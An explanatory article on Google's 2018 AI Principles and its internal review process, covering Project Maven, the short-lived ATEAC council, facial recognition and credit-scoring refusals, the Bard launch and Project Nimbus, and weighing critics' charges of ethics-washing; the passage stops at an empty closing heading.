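# Google's AI Principles reviews and the charge of ethics-washing

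## What did Google promise in 2018, and how did its reviews work?

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. Google set out seven objectives and named four kinds of application that it would not pursue, but it dropped the list of excluded applications when it rewrote the Principles in February 2025. To apply the rules, the company set up internal assessments of its products, research projects and contracts, known as AI Principles reviews. Critics have accused Google of ethics-washing, which means using ethics codes, boards or reviews to look responsible and ward off regulation without changing what the company does. The academic Ben Wagner told The Verge in April 2019 that non-binding principles make this easy, because a company can agree that an issue matters and then carry on as before.

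### Project Maven

Google published the Principles at the end of a dispute over a military contract. In September 2017 it signed an 18-month agreement to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the analysis formed part of the military's targeting workflows. The news site Gizmodo made Google's role public in March 2018 (Fortune, 2018).

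Staff had by then begun to organise. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that an internal letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project at once, and that it write, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

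On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. By then more than 4,000 employees had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene's reasons were at least partly about reputation. Gizmodo's sources, cited in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), recalled her saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company. They also said Google planned to unveil ethical principles for AI the following week. Her division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, worth billions of dollars.

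Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an "ethical charter" to 2017, before the protest, and Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* credits Gennai with co-authoring the Principles that year. The two accounts are compatible, since Google could already have had a draft when the protest broke out. Without a 2017 text to compare with the published Principles, nobody outside the company can tell how much the protest changed them.

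### The text of the Principles

Google introduced the Principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. Under the seven objectives, AI should:

1. benefit society, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias;
3. follow strong safety practices in design and testing;
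4. be accountable to people, with room for feedback, explanation and appeal;
5. incorporate privacy by design;
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence;
7. go only to uses that accord with the other objectives.

For the last of these, Google gave its reviewers four factors to consider: how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. It did not say how much weight to give each.

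The four kinds of application that Google said it would not "design or deploy" were:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm";
- weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
- surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms";
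- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights.

Much depends on the qualifying words. Despite its place on the list, the entry on overall harm is a balancing test, since Google allowed itself to proceed with a materially risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons entry depends on the words "principal purpose" and "directly". It clearly covers a guided missile. Software that identifies objects in drone footage is harder to classify, because its immediate function is to analyse images and a strike may or may not follow. It is therefore unclear whether the text would have ruled out Project Maven, and Google's promise was certainly narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that its staff had asked for. Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military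 in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Reviewers had trouble with the phrase "internationally accepted norms" for years. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the company was still piloting a framework for deciding what counted as such a norm. Google had settled on a minimum of four tests from human rights practice (legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality), and it noted that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance.

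### Who sat on the review bodies

Six months after publishing the Principles, Google described a review structure with three groups. The Responsible Innovation team, which Gennai founded in 2018, ran daily operations and made the first assessments. Its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical and practical advice. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases and those affecting several products. 9to5Google noted at the time that the company did not name the groups' leaders or members. Google also planned an external advisory group, which it announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) and closed within about ten days.

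The review system began with half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021, Google counted hundreds of staff who contributed in some way. Product teams had their own privacy, safety and user-experience specialists, and the Responsible Innovation team worked alongside separate committees for cloud services, hardware and health. The executive council, by then called the Advanced Technology Review Council, was above them all and had a rotating membership of senior product, research and business executives.

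Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations, had two committees of its own. One examined products in development. The other, made up of four senior executives, examined early-stage deals for custom AI systems, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

Google's Responsible Innovation team reported through the corporate side of the company. An undated conference biography, Machine Learning Week's *Jen Gennai*, gives her title as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs". In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and presented this as a sign of maturity and a step towards more centralised governance. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a digest of reporting from early 2024, when Google was breaking up the team, describes that office as part of global affairs. If the biography predates the move, Gennai's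 team changed offices in 2022 but stayed in the same division.

### The four stages of a review

Google summarized the procedure on one page, *The AI Principles Review Process*, cautioning that each review is unique. It divided the work into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment.

Any team could ask for advice, and by 2021 Google was encouraging employees at every level to apply. Reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers, products and customer deals for higher-risk projects, then identified which of the Principles were relevant. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) says that project teams in sensitive fields "can" undertake a formal review, which is weaker than requiring one. In 2021, the executive council decided that Google should not launch any large language model without a full review. By 2023, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*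 (2023), the company was reviewing all its generative AI projects and had more than doubled its yearly total to over 500 reviews.

**Analysis.** Reviewers estimated the scale of possible benefits and harms, consulted internal specialists in fields such as security and machine-learning fairness, and looked for earlier decisions on similar technology. Google called this "similar to a case law process". From 2022 they also used a more formal framework that defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They first estimated risk without safeguards, and they also counted the harm of not launching, for instance when a medical tool might help patients who had no alternative.

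A review of speech synthesis research set a precedent for later projects. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes a research paper on a system that could adapt to a new voice with far less data than usual. The system could help people who had lost their own voice, but also impostors. Reviewers cleared the paper because the system needed better recordings than an impostor could easily collect online, and because listeners could still tell the imitation from the speaker. Google did not release the code or the models. Reviewers later escalated several other speech projects to the executive council, which turned the case into company policy. Google explained in 2020 that products could use synthetic speech with user consent and with on-device privacy and security safeguards, but that teams could not release the models as open source.

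Reviewers decided whether Google should pursue the application. If the decision might affect several products, the executive council made it instead, and could order major changes or stop a project. In either case, Google could add the outcome to an internal library of cases for later reviewers to consult.

**Adjustment.** Reviewers recommended tests, such as checks for unfair bias, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. They brought in outside advisers if necessary. Google's page simplifies the order of the steps, because the company's 2020 account placed this work before the final decision, and many decisions were approvals with conditions. Google reported in 2022 that most reviews ended in approval for launch, provided the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

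### Facial recognition, from request to product

In the best-documented case, companies in several industries had asked Google Cloud for facial recognition. Google could have sold it as a general-purpose API (application programming interface), which would let a customer's software send images to Google's system and receive the results. Cloud's product reviewers proposed not offering one. In 2018 the executive council agreed and told the team to work on narrower tools.

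Google announced the decision on 13 December 2018 in a post about its AI work in Asia, which Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported. Google worded it as a pause, saying it would not offer a facial recognition API before working through "important technology and policy questions". The decision did not cover Google's own devices. The Nest Hub Max, a smart display for the home, shipped with a face-matching feature that Google left off by default and designed to run on the device after setup.

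Celebrity Recognition was the first product to follow from the council's advice. Film, television and sports companies wanted to search their archives for well-known people. During development, Google commissioned BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit consultancy, to identify the human rights risks and recommend ways to reduce them, using the United Nations' guiding principles for business. The published summary is BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019). The executive council approved the tool before Google released it on 30 October 2019. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) listed its safeguards that day.

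| What BSR found | What BSR recommended | What Google announced at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed definition of "celebrity", so a database might include children | Include only people who have deliberately sought a public role | A fixed list of actors and athletes, to which customers cannot add names |
| Consent that is hard to record and track across several companies | Let celebrities opt out | An opt-out request form |
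| Greater danger in news, user-generated and closed-circuit footage than in mainstream film | Limit the permitted content through special terms of service | Professionally produced content only, under expanded terms |
| Heavy dependence on customers using the tool responsibly | Define who may and may not buy it | A manual check that each customer is an established media company or partner with an approved use |
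| Little insight for Google into what customers do with the tool | Hold regular feedback sessions with customers and train them | No such measure among the listed safeguards |

Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) of BSR judged in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that the product carried a "significantly lower" human rights risk after the changes. Google had paid for the work, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment left out data on how well the API performed, which was reviewed separately. This omission matters because BSR itself warned that such a product might recognise people of some races more accurately than others. Google wrote in 2020 that it had done its own extensive fairness testing.

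Google could not address some of the risks through its terms. BSR expected police and other agencies to start asking media companies to find, blur or remove footage of particular people once they knew the companies could. It also noted that customers Google turned away could buy a similar tool from a competitor with fewer controls, so it called for industry-wide standards and regulation.

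## Why do critics say the reviews lacked independence and transparency?

Most of what outsiders know about the AI Principles reviews comes from Google or from a consultancy that Google paid. Critics object that Google's own staff judged its projects and that the company chose which judgments to publish. Many of them call this ethics-washing, a term that covers three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

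### Motive, regulation and decisions

One claim is that Google set up the reviews to ward off regulation. Proving this would require evidence of what executives intended, such as planning documents or lobbying papers in which Google cited the reviews as a reason for lighter rules. Google's public statements do not settle the matter. Google wrote in 2020 that regulation could offer "helpful guidelines", but a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill.

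The reviews might have held regulation back, whether or not Google intended it. Testing this requires comparing what lawmakers did with what they would have done without the companies' promises. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nearly three years after Google published the Principles, so voluntary rules did not prevent legislation there. The rules may still have delayed or softened it, but that is much harder to establish.

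Critics also say that the reviews did not change what Google built or sold. This claim is the easiest to test because one counterexample would disprove it, and Google describes one in credit scoring. In 2019, one of Google Cloud's review committees considered products for assessing creditworthiness. According to Google, the committee concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it reaffirmed that view in mid-2020. The committee for custom deals then turned down many proposals from the same field, and Cloud paused all such work. If the account is accurate, the reviews led Google to turn away some business. Google did not say how many deals it refused or what they were worth.

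One of these claims can be true while another is false. A sincere and effective review could still persuade a legislature not to regulate companies, and a review set up for show could stop a project if the staff running it took it seriously.

### Wagner's criteria

Wagner (2018) makes the best-known version of the argument about regulation in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in May 2018. Wagner observed that policymakers agreed that "something must be done" about technology but not on what. Ethics gave them an easy option, and in his view it had become the new name for industry self-regulation. A framework meant to go beyond the law could also serve as an excuse to ignore it.

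Wagner gave two main examples. In the first, a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's sister company, stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. In the second, the European Commission planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. People can go to court if a company violates their rights, but not if it breaches an ethical guideline.

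Wagner set out six minimum criteria for separating serious ("thick") ethical frameworks from "thin" ones. These can be applied to Google's process as it stood before 2025, but Wagner did not examine the AI Principles reviews, and his examples cannot show why Google created them.

| Wagner's criterion | Google's process before 2025 |
|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders | Partly met: Google consulted outside groups and commissioned some expert assessments, but not for every case |
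| A mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public | Not met: every body with a decision to make consisted of Google staff or executives |
| Transparent procedures that show why decisions were taken | Partly met: Google published the stages of a review and its reasons in a few cases of its own choosing |
| A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for including some values over others | Mostly met: the list stayed the same from June 2018, though Google gave its items no weights and could rewrite it alone |
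| Ethics that does not replace fundamental or human rights | Partly met: the Principles referred to human rights, but gave people harmed by a product no legal claim |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, especially where the two conflict | Not met: the Principles did not explain what Google would do if a national law demanded something they ruled out |

Google defends keeping the decisions in-house on the grounds that its committees took advice from specialists across the company, so that decisions were not made "in a vacuum". Outsiders would have found it hard to learn about a project early enough to influence its design. Confidentiality also makes sense because a review may deal with an unreleased product or a customer's plans, and staff may speak more freely if they do not expect their doubts to be published.

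These are good reasons not to publish case files, but weaker reasons to keep every outsider from seeing them, since Wagner's criterion allows private oversight. Google could have let an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement read the files and report only on whether reviewers had followed the Principles.

### The outside council of 2019

Google did try to bring in outsiders. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which would consider difficult questions under the Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. It appointed eight members:

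- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studied privacy;
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician;
- De Kai, a specialist in natural language processing;
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, an automation company working in energy and defence;
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist with a long record in AI ethics;
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank;
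- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information;
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

Gibbens was a contentious choice so soon after Project Maven, but most of the anger was about James. Employees objected to the Heritage Foundation's positions on LGBTQ rights, immigration and climate change. A drafter of the protest letter told MIT Technology Review (*Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council*, 2019) that AI failed exactly the groups that the foundation's policies already aimed to harm. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed the letter, and the number of employees later rose to nearly 2,500. Google closed the council on 4 April. It explained only that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and said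 it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The staff petition was about who sat on the council, but several specialists interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* were more worried about how little it could do, which replacing James would not have changed. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, wanted ethics boards to have real oversight authority and companies to publish their criteria for choosing members. Otherwise, she said, the public could not tell whether a board was a moral compass or "another rubber stamp". Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness said such a group needed the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that changed so quickly. A Vox article quoted in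 Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) proposed that a future board publish its recommendations and that Google explain whether it had followed them.

Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, defended the council as a source of advice and wrote that Google had never meant it to control the company. Its members were to spend a whole day of their first meeting "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition, and she believed that Google had deliberately picked people who would speak bluntly. But she also complained, DIGIT reported, that there was no transparency over the council. She may well be right that the meeting would have produced a better policy, but the council could not have made Google adopt it, and that was the objection of those who wanted a body with authority. Outsiders can make binding decisions at a large technology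 company, at least on some subjects. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board.

In 2020 Google started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a lower-profile advisory group of academics and leaders of community organisations that met the company every quarter. Google said the discussions helped to shape its "decision-making frameworks", and the group probably contributed more regularly than ATEAC would have. But Google did not say that the group could examine individual cases or reverse decisions about them.

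### What the published figures leave out

In December 2018 Google announced that it had completed more than 100 reviews. It said that most of the projects had "aligned" with the Principles, that it had modified some, and that in a "small number" of cases it had held back, but it gave no figures for these groups. Its example of a modified project was research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading by computer, where researchers clearly set out how the technology could assist people and what its limitations were. As Google described it, this changed how researchers presented the work. Readers could not tell whether other projects had changed more.

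Google's later totals, and its statement that most reviews ended in approval, do not tell a reader how often it refused either.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose that reviewers stopped two projects in a hundred. Teams might have known the Principles well enough to avoid proposing anything doubtful, in which case the rules worked better than the count suggests. Reviewers might instead have approved nearly everything, or the riskiest teams might never have asked for a review. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know:

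- how many projects in sensitive fields went ahead without a review;
- how many reviews ended in approval, in approval with conditions or in refusal, and which of the Principles decided the matter;
- how often senior executives overruled the reviewers;
- whether Google checked after launch that teams had kept to the conditions.

Google could publish all of this as yearly totals without naming a product or a customer, so confidentiality is a poor defence against this criticism.

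Google was also sometimes guarded about its procedures. In 2021 it reported that it had made its publication review, the separate approval process for research papers, more consistent and transparent. When Tech Brew (2022) asked whether the process had changed, Google declined to say. Alex Hanna, who had left the company's ethical AI team, called the process "arbitrary" and said the outcome depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got.

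### Whittaker's structural argument

Meredith Whittaker makes a broader case, which would hold even if every reviewer were competent and sincere. She joined Google in 2006, led its Open Research group and co-founded the AI Now Institute. She was still a Google employee when she was first author of the institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018). She and her co-authors argued that the public could compare a company's decision with its principles afterwards, but could neither see how the company had reached it nor reverse it. They also warned that this "trust us" approach could "displace or forestall" binding regulation.

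The critics cited Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Human rights organisations had condemned the project, and the Principles excluded technologies whose purpose contravened human rights, but Google had not cancelled it by the time the critics' report came out. The critics also cited an experiment in which telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics made no observed difference to their decisions. This result is evidence against relying on codes alone, but weaker evidence about Google, which had added a review procedure to its code. The critics' proposed remedies included giving ordinary employees seats on company boards and giving outside experts the right to audit important systems and publish their findings.

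Whittaker helped organise the November 2018 walkout, in which about 20,000 employees protested at how Google handled sexual harassment. In April 2019, she and fellow organiser Claire Stapleton accused the company of retaliating against them, Kowitt (2019) reported in Fortune. According to an account carried by the AI Now Institute, Whittaker wrote that after ATEAC closed, Google told her she could keep her job only if she gave up both AI Now and her AI ethics work. Google responded that it prohibited retaliation and investigated all allegations. VentureBeat acknowledged that the timing might be a coincidence.

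Meredith Whittaker left Google in July 2019. In her farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she called ethical principles and in-house reviews "a positive step", but said that accountable AI would require structural change in how technology companies were run. She argued that Google was gaining "largely unchecked power" through the ordinary pursuit of quarterly earnings, and that its leaders had no incentive to understand where this was taking the company. On this view, a company cannot act as its own check when ethics and earnings conflict, because its reviewers answer to executives, who answer to shareholders.

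Two years later Whittaker extended the argument to the outside experts who might provide such a check. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) she pointed out that modern AI research depends on data and computing power that a few companies own. Universities have come to rely on these companies, much as American science relied on the military during the Cold War, which gives the companies influence over what is known about their products. In a passage quoted by the sociologist Casilli, she accuses the companies of funding and promoting "their weakest critics", often organisations concerned with AI ethics. If she is right, an outside board would be of limited use when its members needed Google's money or computers for their own research.

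The credit scoring decisions count against the strongest version of her argument, because Google did turn business away. Whittaker could reply that a discriminatory credit product would have brought lawsuits and bad publicity, so refusal was also the prudent commercial choice. Settling the point would require cases in which Google gave up large profits without facing much risk to its reputation. Companies under similar pressure also behave differently. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and found considerable variation in how firms used ethics, so ownership is unlikely to explain everything. Her point about independence does not require that it should, because even when reviewers decide well, the same executives can later change the decision, and nobody outside has the power to stop them.

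### Evidence from ethics staff

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, identifies three beliefs common in technology companies that conflict with ethics work: that technology can solve social problems, that talent earns authority, and that markets should decide. After ATEAC collapsed, Metcalf told MIT Technology Review that companies are comfortable with ethics as the daily work of finding and reducing harms, but "terrified" of ethics as a judgment that might end a product line. Google's reviewers did at least sometimes make the kind of judgment he said companies feared, as in the decisions on facial recognition and credit scoring.

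*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined how responsible AI work is done day to day. The researchers approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom did or had done such work at technology companies. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. One of the four researchers worked at Google Research, but the study does not name the companies, so it is evidence about the industry and cannot show what happened at Google in particular.

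Researchers found that official policy often had little connection with practice or results, for three main reasons. First, companies put product launches ahead of ethics. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Second, companies rewarded staff for measurable gains, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement recalled that his team had to prove that a safeguard would save more money than it cost, and he never saw anyone do so. Third, frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships on which ethics staff relied, and the same intern had three managers in three months. Staff therefore had to press their objections as individuals, at some risk to their careers, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

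The study partly supports Google's approach. Most interviewees had no formal review process, and the few whose companies had introduced mandatory assessments and committee approval for sensitive uses generally welcomed them. Google had such committees, including an executive council that could stop a project. But the interviewees also wanted reviews to be compulsory and to start early, whereas Google for years let many teams decide whether to request one. Google also went through reorganisations, moving the Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and beginning to break it up by early 2024.

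Ali and colleagues thought "ethics-washing" was too simple a description of what they saw, because staff did sometimes get products changed. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, had already warned against the opposite mistake, "ethics-bashing", in which people reduce ethics to boards and self-governance schemes and then dismiss all of it because companies misuse them. The writer Adam Greenfield came close to this when he welcomed the end of ATEAC as the removal of a "fig leaf" and said he could not imagine any such panel standing in the way of the market. Wagner and Whittaker, by contrast, thought ethical work inside companies could do good, but they wanted someone outside with the power to check it. Bietti's warning is not an argument against outside checks or against publishing figures on outcomes. If Google's reviewers were as rigorous as the company maintained, outside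 inspection would have let them prove it.

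## Did commercial pressure decide cases before 2025?

No outsider inspected the case files, so the evidence on individual decisions comes from cases that Google chose to describe or that employees leaked. A refusal is better evidence of the reviewers' authority if Google lost something by it. An approval supports the critics if executives overrode the reviewers' advice for business reasons.

### The refusals and what they cost

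Google's first large refusal came four months after it published the Principles. On 8 October 2018, it said it would not bid on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a $10 billion contract for a single company to run a cloud system for the Pentagon's data. Detrick (2018) reported in Fortune that Google gave two reasons: it "couldn't be assured" the work would align with the Principles, and parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications. Google did not elaborate on the first reason, so outsiders do not know which Principle was at issue or what reviewers had advised.

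The second reason alone made a winning bid unlikely. Google had provisional certification to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance, Firstpost noted. Google also said it would have competed for "portions" of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. It may have hoped to take only the parts that fit the Principles. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a $9 billion cloud contract to Google and three other companies, The New York Times reported in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Google therefore probably lost little by withdrawing from JEDI.

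Google's refusals of credit-scoring deals are better evidence in its favor. Reuters (2021) described them after interviewing the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2020, a financial company wanted Google Cloud's help in deciding whom to lend to. Google's deal-review committee, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project in October because of the risk of bias. It had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company, and the general pause on such deals followed. Reuters reported that the committee had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, whereas Google elsewhere described its deals committee as four senior executives, and neither source explains the difference.

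Google Cloud's committee turned away paying customers for AI credit scoring, even though Cloud expected the field to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Reuters gave no value for the four deals themselves. The committee also told the sales team that Cloud hoped to develop credit products someday.

Google's executive council decided in 2020 to hold back new services that read emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. Cloud's product committee then blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that Google had planned to add to an image-analysis tool. The tool had sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. When Reuters reported on the decisions, Google was still reviewing that older feature and might drop it. Google had never sold detection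 of the new emotions or the facial recognition API it declined to offer in 2018, so refusing them meant giving up possible revenue but no existing customers.

The refusal that hurt Google's business most may have been one it did not advertise. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the process, that the company judged it too risky to release. It is unclear whether AI Principles reviewers made that judgment. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable product for consumers. Its caution had lost it a lead, but nobody at Google could have known in 2020 how much it would lose, so the case is not evidence that the company would have withheld Meena if it had known.

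### Bard

By December 2022 Google's executives had a much better idea of what they might lose by waiting. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, ordered a range of AI products immediately. He turned to Kent Walker to persuade the executive council to abandon its usual caution, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Jen Gennai, the head of the Responsible Innovation team, attended the council's meeting. In a recording reviewed by the newspaper, she recalled Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

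At a meeting with her own team that month, Gennai suggested that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Products would still need 100 percent on child safety, but for fairness, a measure of bias, she said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

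One employee who tested Bard, Google's new chatbot, reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research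 and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

In her reply, Gennai explained why she considered the recommendation out of place, and she did not deny removing it. The remaining dispute is over whether her edits made the risks look smaller, which an outsider could settle only by comparing the two versions. Unless the executives heard about the reviewers' objection in some other way, they approved the launch without knowing the reviewers' main conclusion. Gennai's rule about experiments also fits poorly with Google's published procedure, under which reviewers decided whether to pursue an application or left the decision to the executive council. The "experiment" label also mattered commercially. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of a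 product called an experiment.

Google said it had limited the launch because of these internal debates, which would mean the review changed the terms of the release. Some employees also thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president of search, later rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced its own AI search product. She was testifying in Google's defence at an antitrust trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023).

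Reid's denial is hard to reconcile with Walker's instructions to the council. Google kept one chatbot from the public in 2020 and released another in 2023 against the advice of the two people assigned to review it. Better safeguards may partly explain the change. But Gennai's recollection of the meeting is strong evidence that competition influenced the decision, because Walker told the council what the company wanted about three months before the reviewers submitted their risk evaluation.

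Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports further accusations from a former employee, who said Google assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadlines, and that many reviewers lacked a technical background. Google called these "old claims" that reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launched products. The source was anonymous and may have been among those who spoke to other reporters, so the interview is weak independent confirmation.

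### Project Nimbus

Google received warnings about Project Nimbus before it signed the contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. In December 2020, a Google lawyer had told executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

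Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants assessed the deal early the next year. They warned that Israeli agencies might use Google's services in ways that contributed to human rights abuses, including in the West Bank, according to documents seen by The New York Times. The consultants were from BSR, which had assessed Celebrity Recognition. BSR recommended that Google withhold AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, write the AI Principles into the contract, and check how customers used the services.

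Google had adopted most of BSR's advice on Celebrity Recognition. But it did not withhold the AI tools in Israel, although it had withheld them in other countries, and the Israeli government did not add the Principles to the contract. Checks would also be difficult because Google expected "very limited visibility" into how its software would be used, according to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

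The New York Times found that Google expected $1.26 billion in revenue over seven years, with the largest share, $525 million, coming from Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Intercept reported an estimate of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to Israeli banks and companies. Either sum was small for a company with sales of $258 billion in 2021, so the revenue does not fully explain the decision. But Google Cloud was struggling to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, and the contract gave it credibility with military and intelligence customers. Roberto González, a professor who studies technology companies' military business, said it showed them that Google was "open for business". Following BSR's advice would have meant offering less to the Ministry of Defense, the most valuable customer in the deal.

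Google has long said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, and that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. When an employee asked Walker in October 2024 how the company ensured that Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles, Walker cited the same two documents. Google also told The New York Times that it followed "a consistent process" for government contracts, including compliance with the Principles.

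Israeli documents cast doubt on how much protection those terms offer. According to a contract overview on the government's procurement site, "adjusted" terms replace Google's own, and Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms were confidential. The documents seen by The New York Times indicate that Israel accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its rules. But in October 2025 +972 Magazine, in a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported the opposite, citing leaked ministry documents that included a finalised contract. These prohibited Google from restricting Israel's access, even if Israel violated Google's terms of service, and set heavy financial penalties if Google did so. If the leaked contract is authentic, it is better evidence of what Google finally agreed to than papers from the negotiations. Google declined to say which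 of Israel's demands it had accepted, but said that nothing had changed and called the investigation another attempt to imply otherwise.

Microsoft, which worked for the Israeli military under separate contracts, cut off one unit's access to some services in September 2025 after reports of mass surveillance. Google's contract may have prevented it from doing the same, which made the assessment before signing more important.

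The documents support the critics by showing that Google knowingly took on risks for a strategically valuable contract, but they do not show that executives overruled an AI Principles review. Neither The New York Times nor The Intercept reports whether the Cloud deals committee considered the Nimbus contract or, if it did, what it decided.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on reducing emissions from the electricity grid, later accused the company of talking about its good works while avoiding the subject of Nimbus. She told Breese (2026) that her own project was "building the nice face of the devil" (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

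### The request from an Israeli contractor

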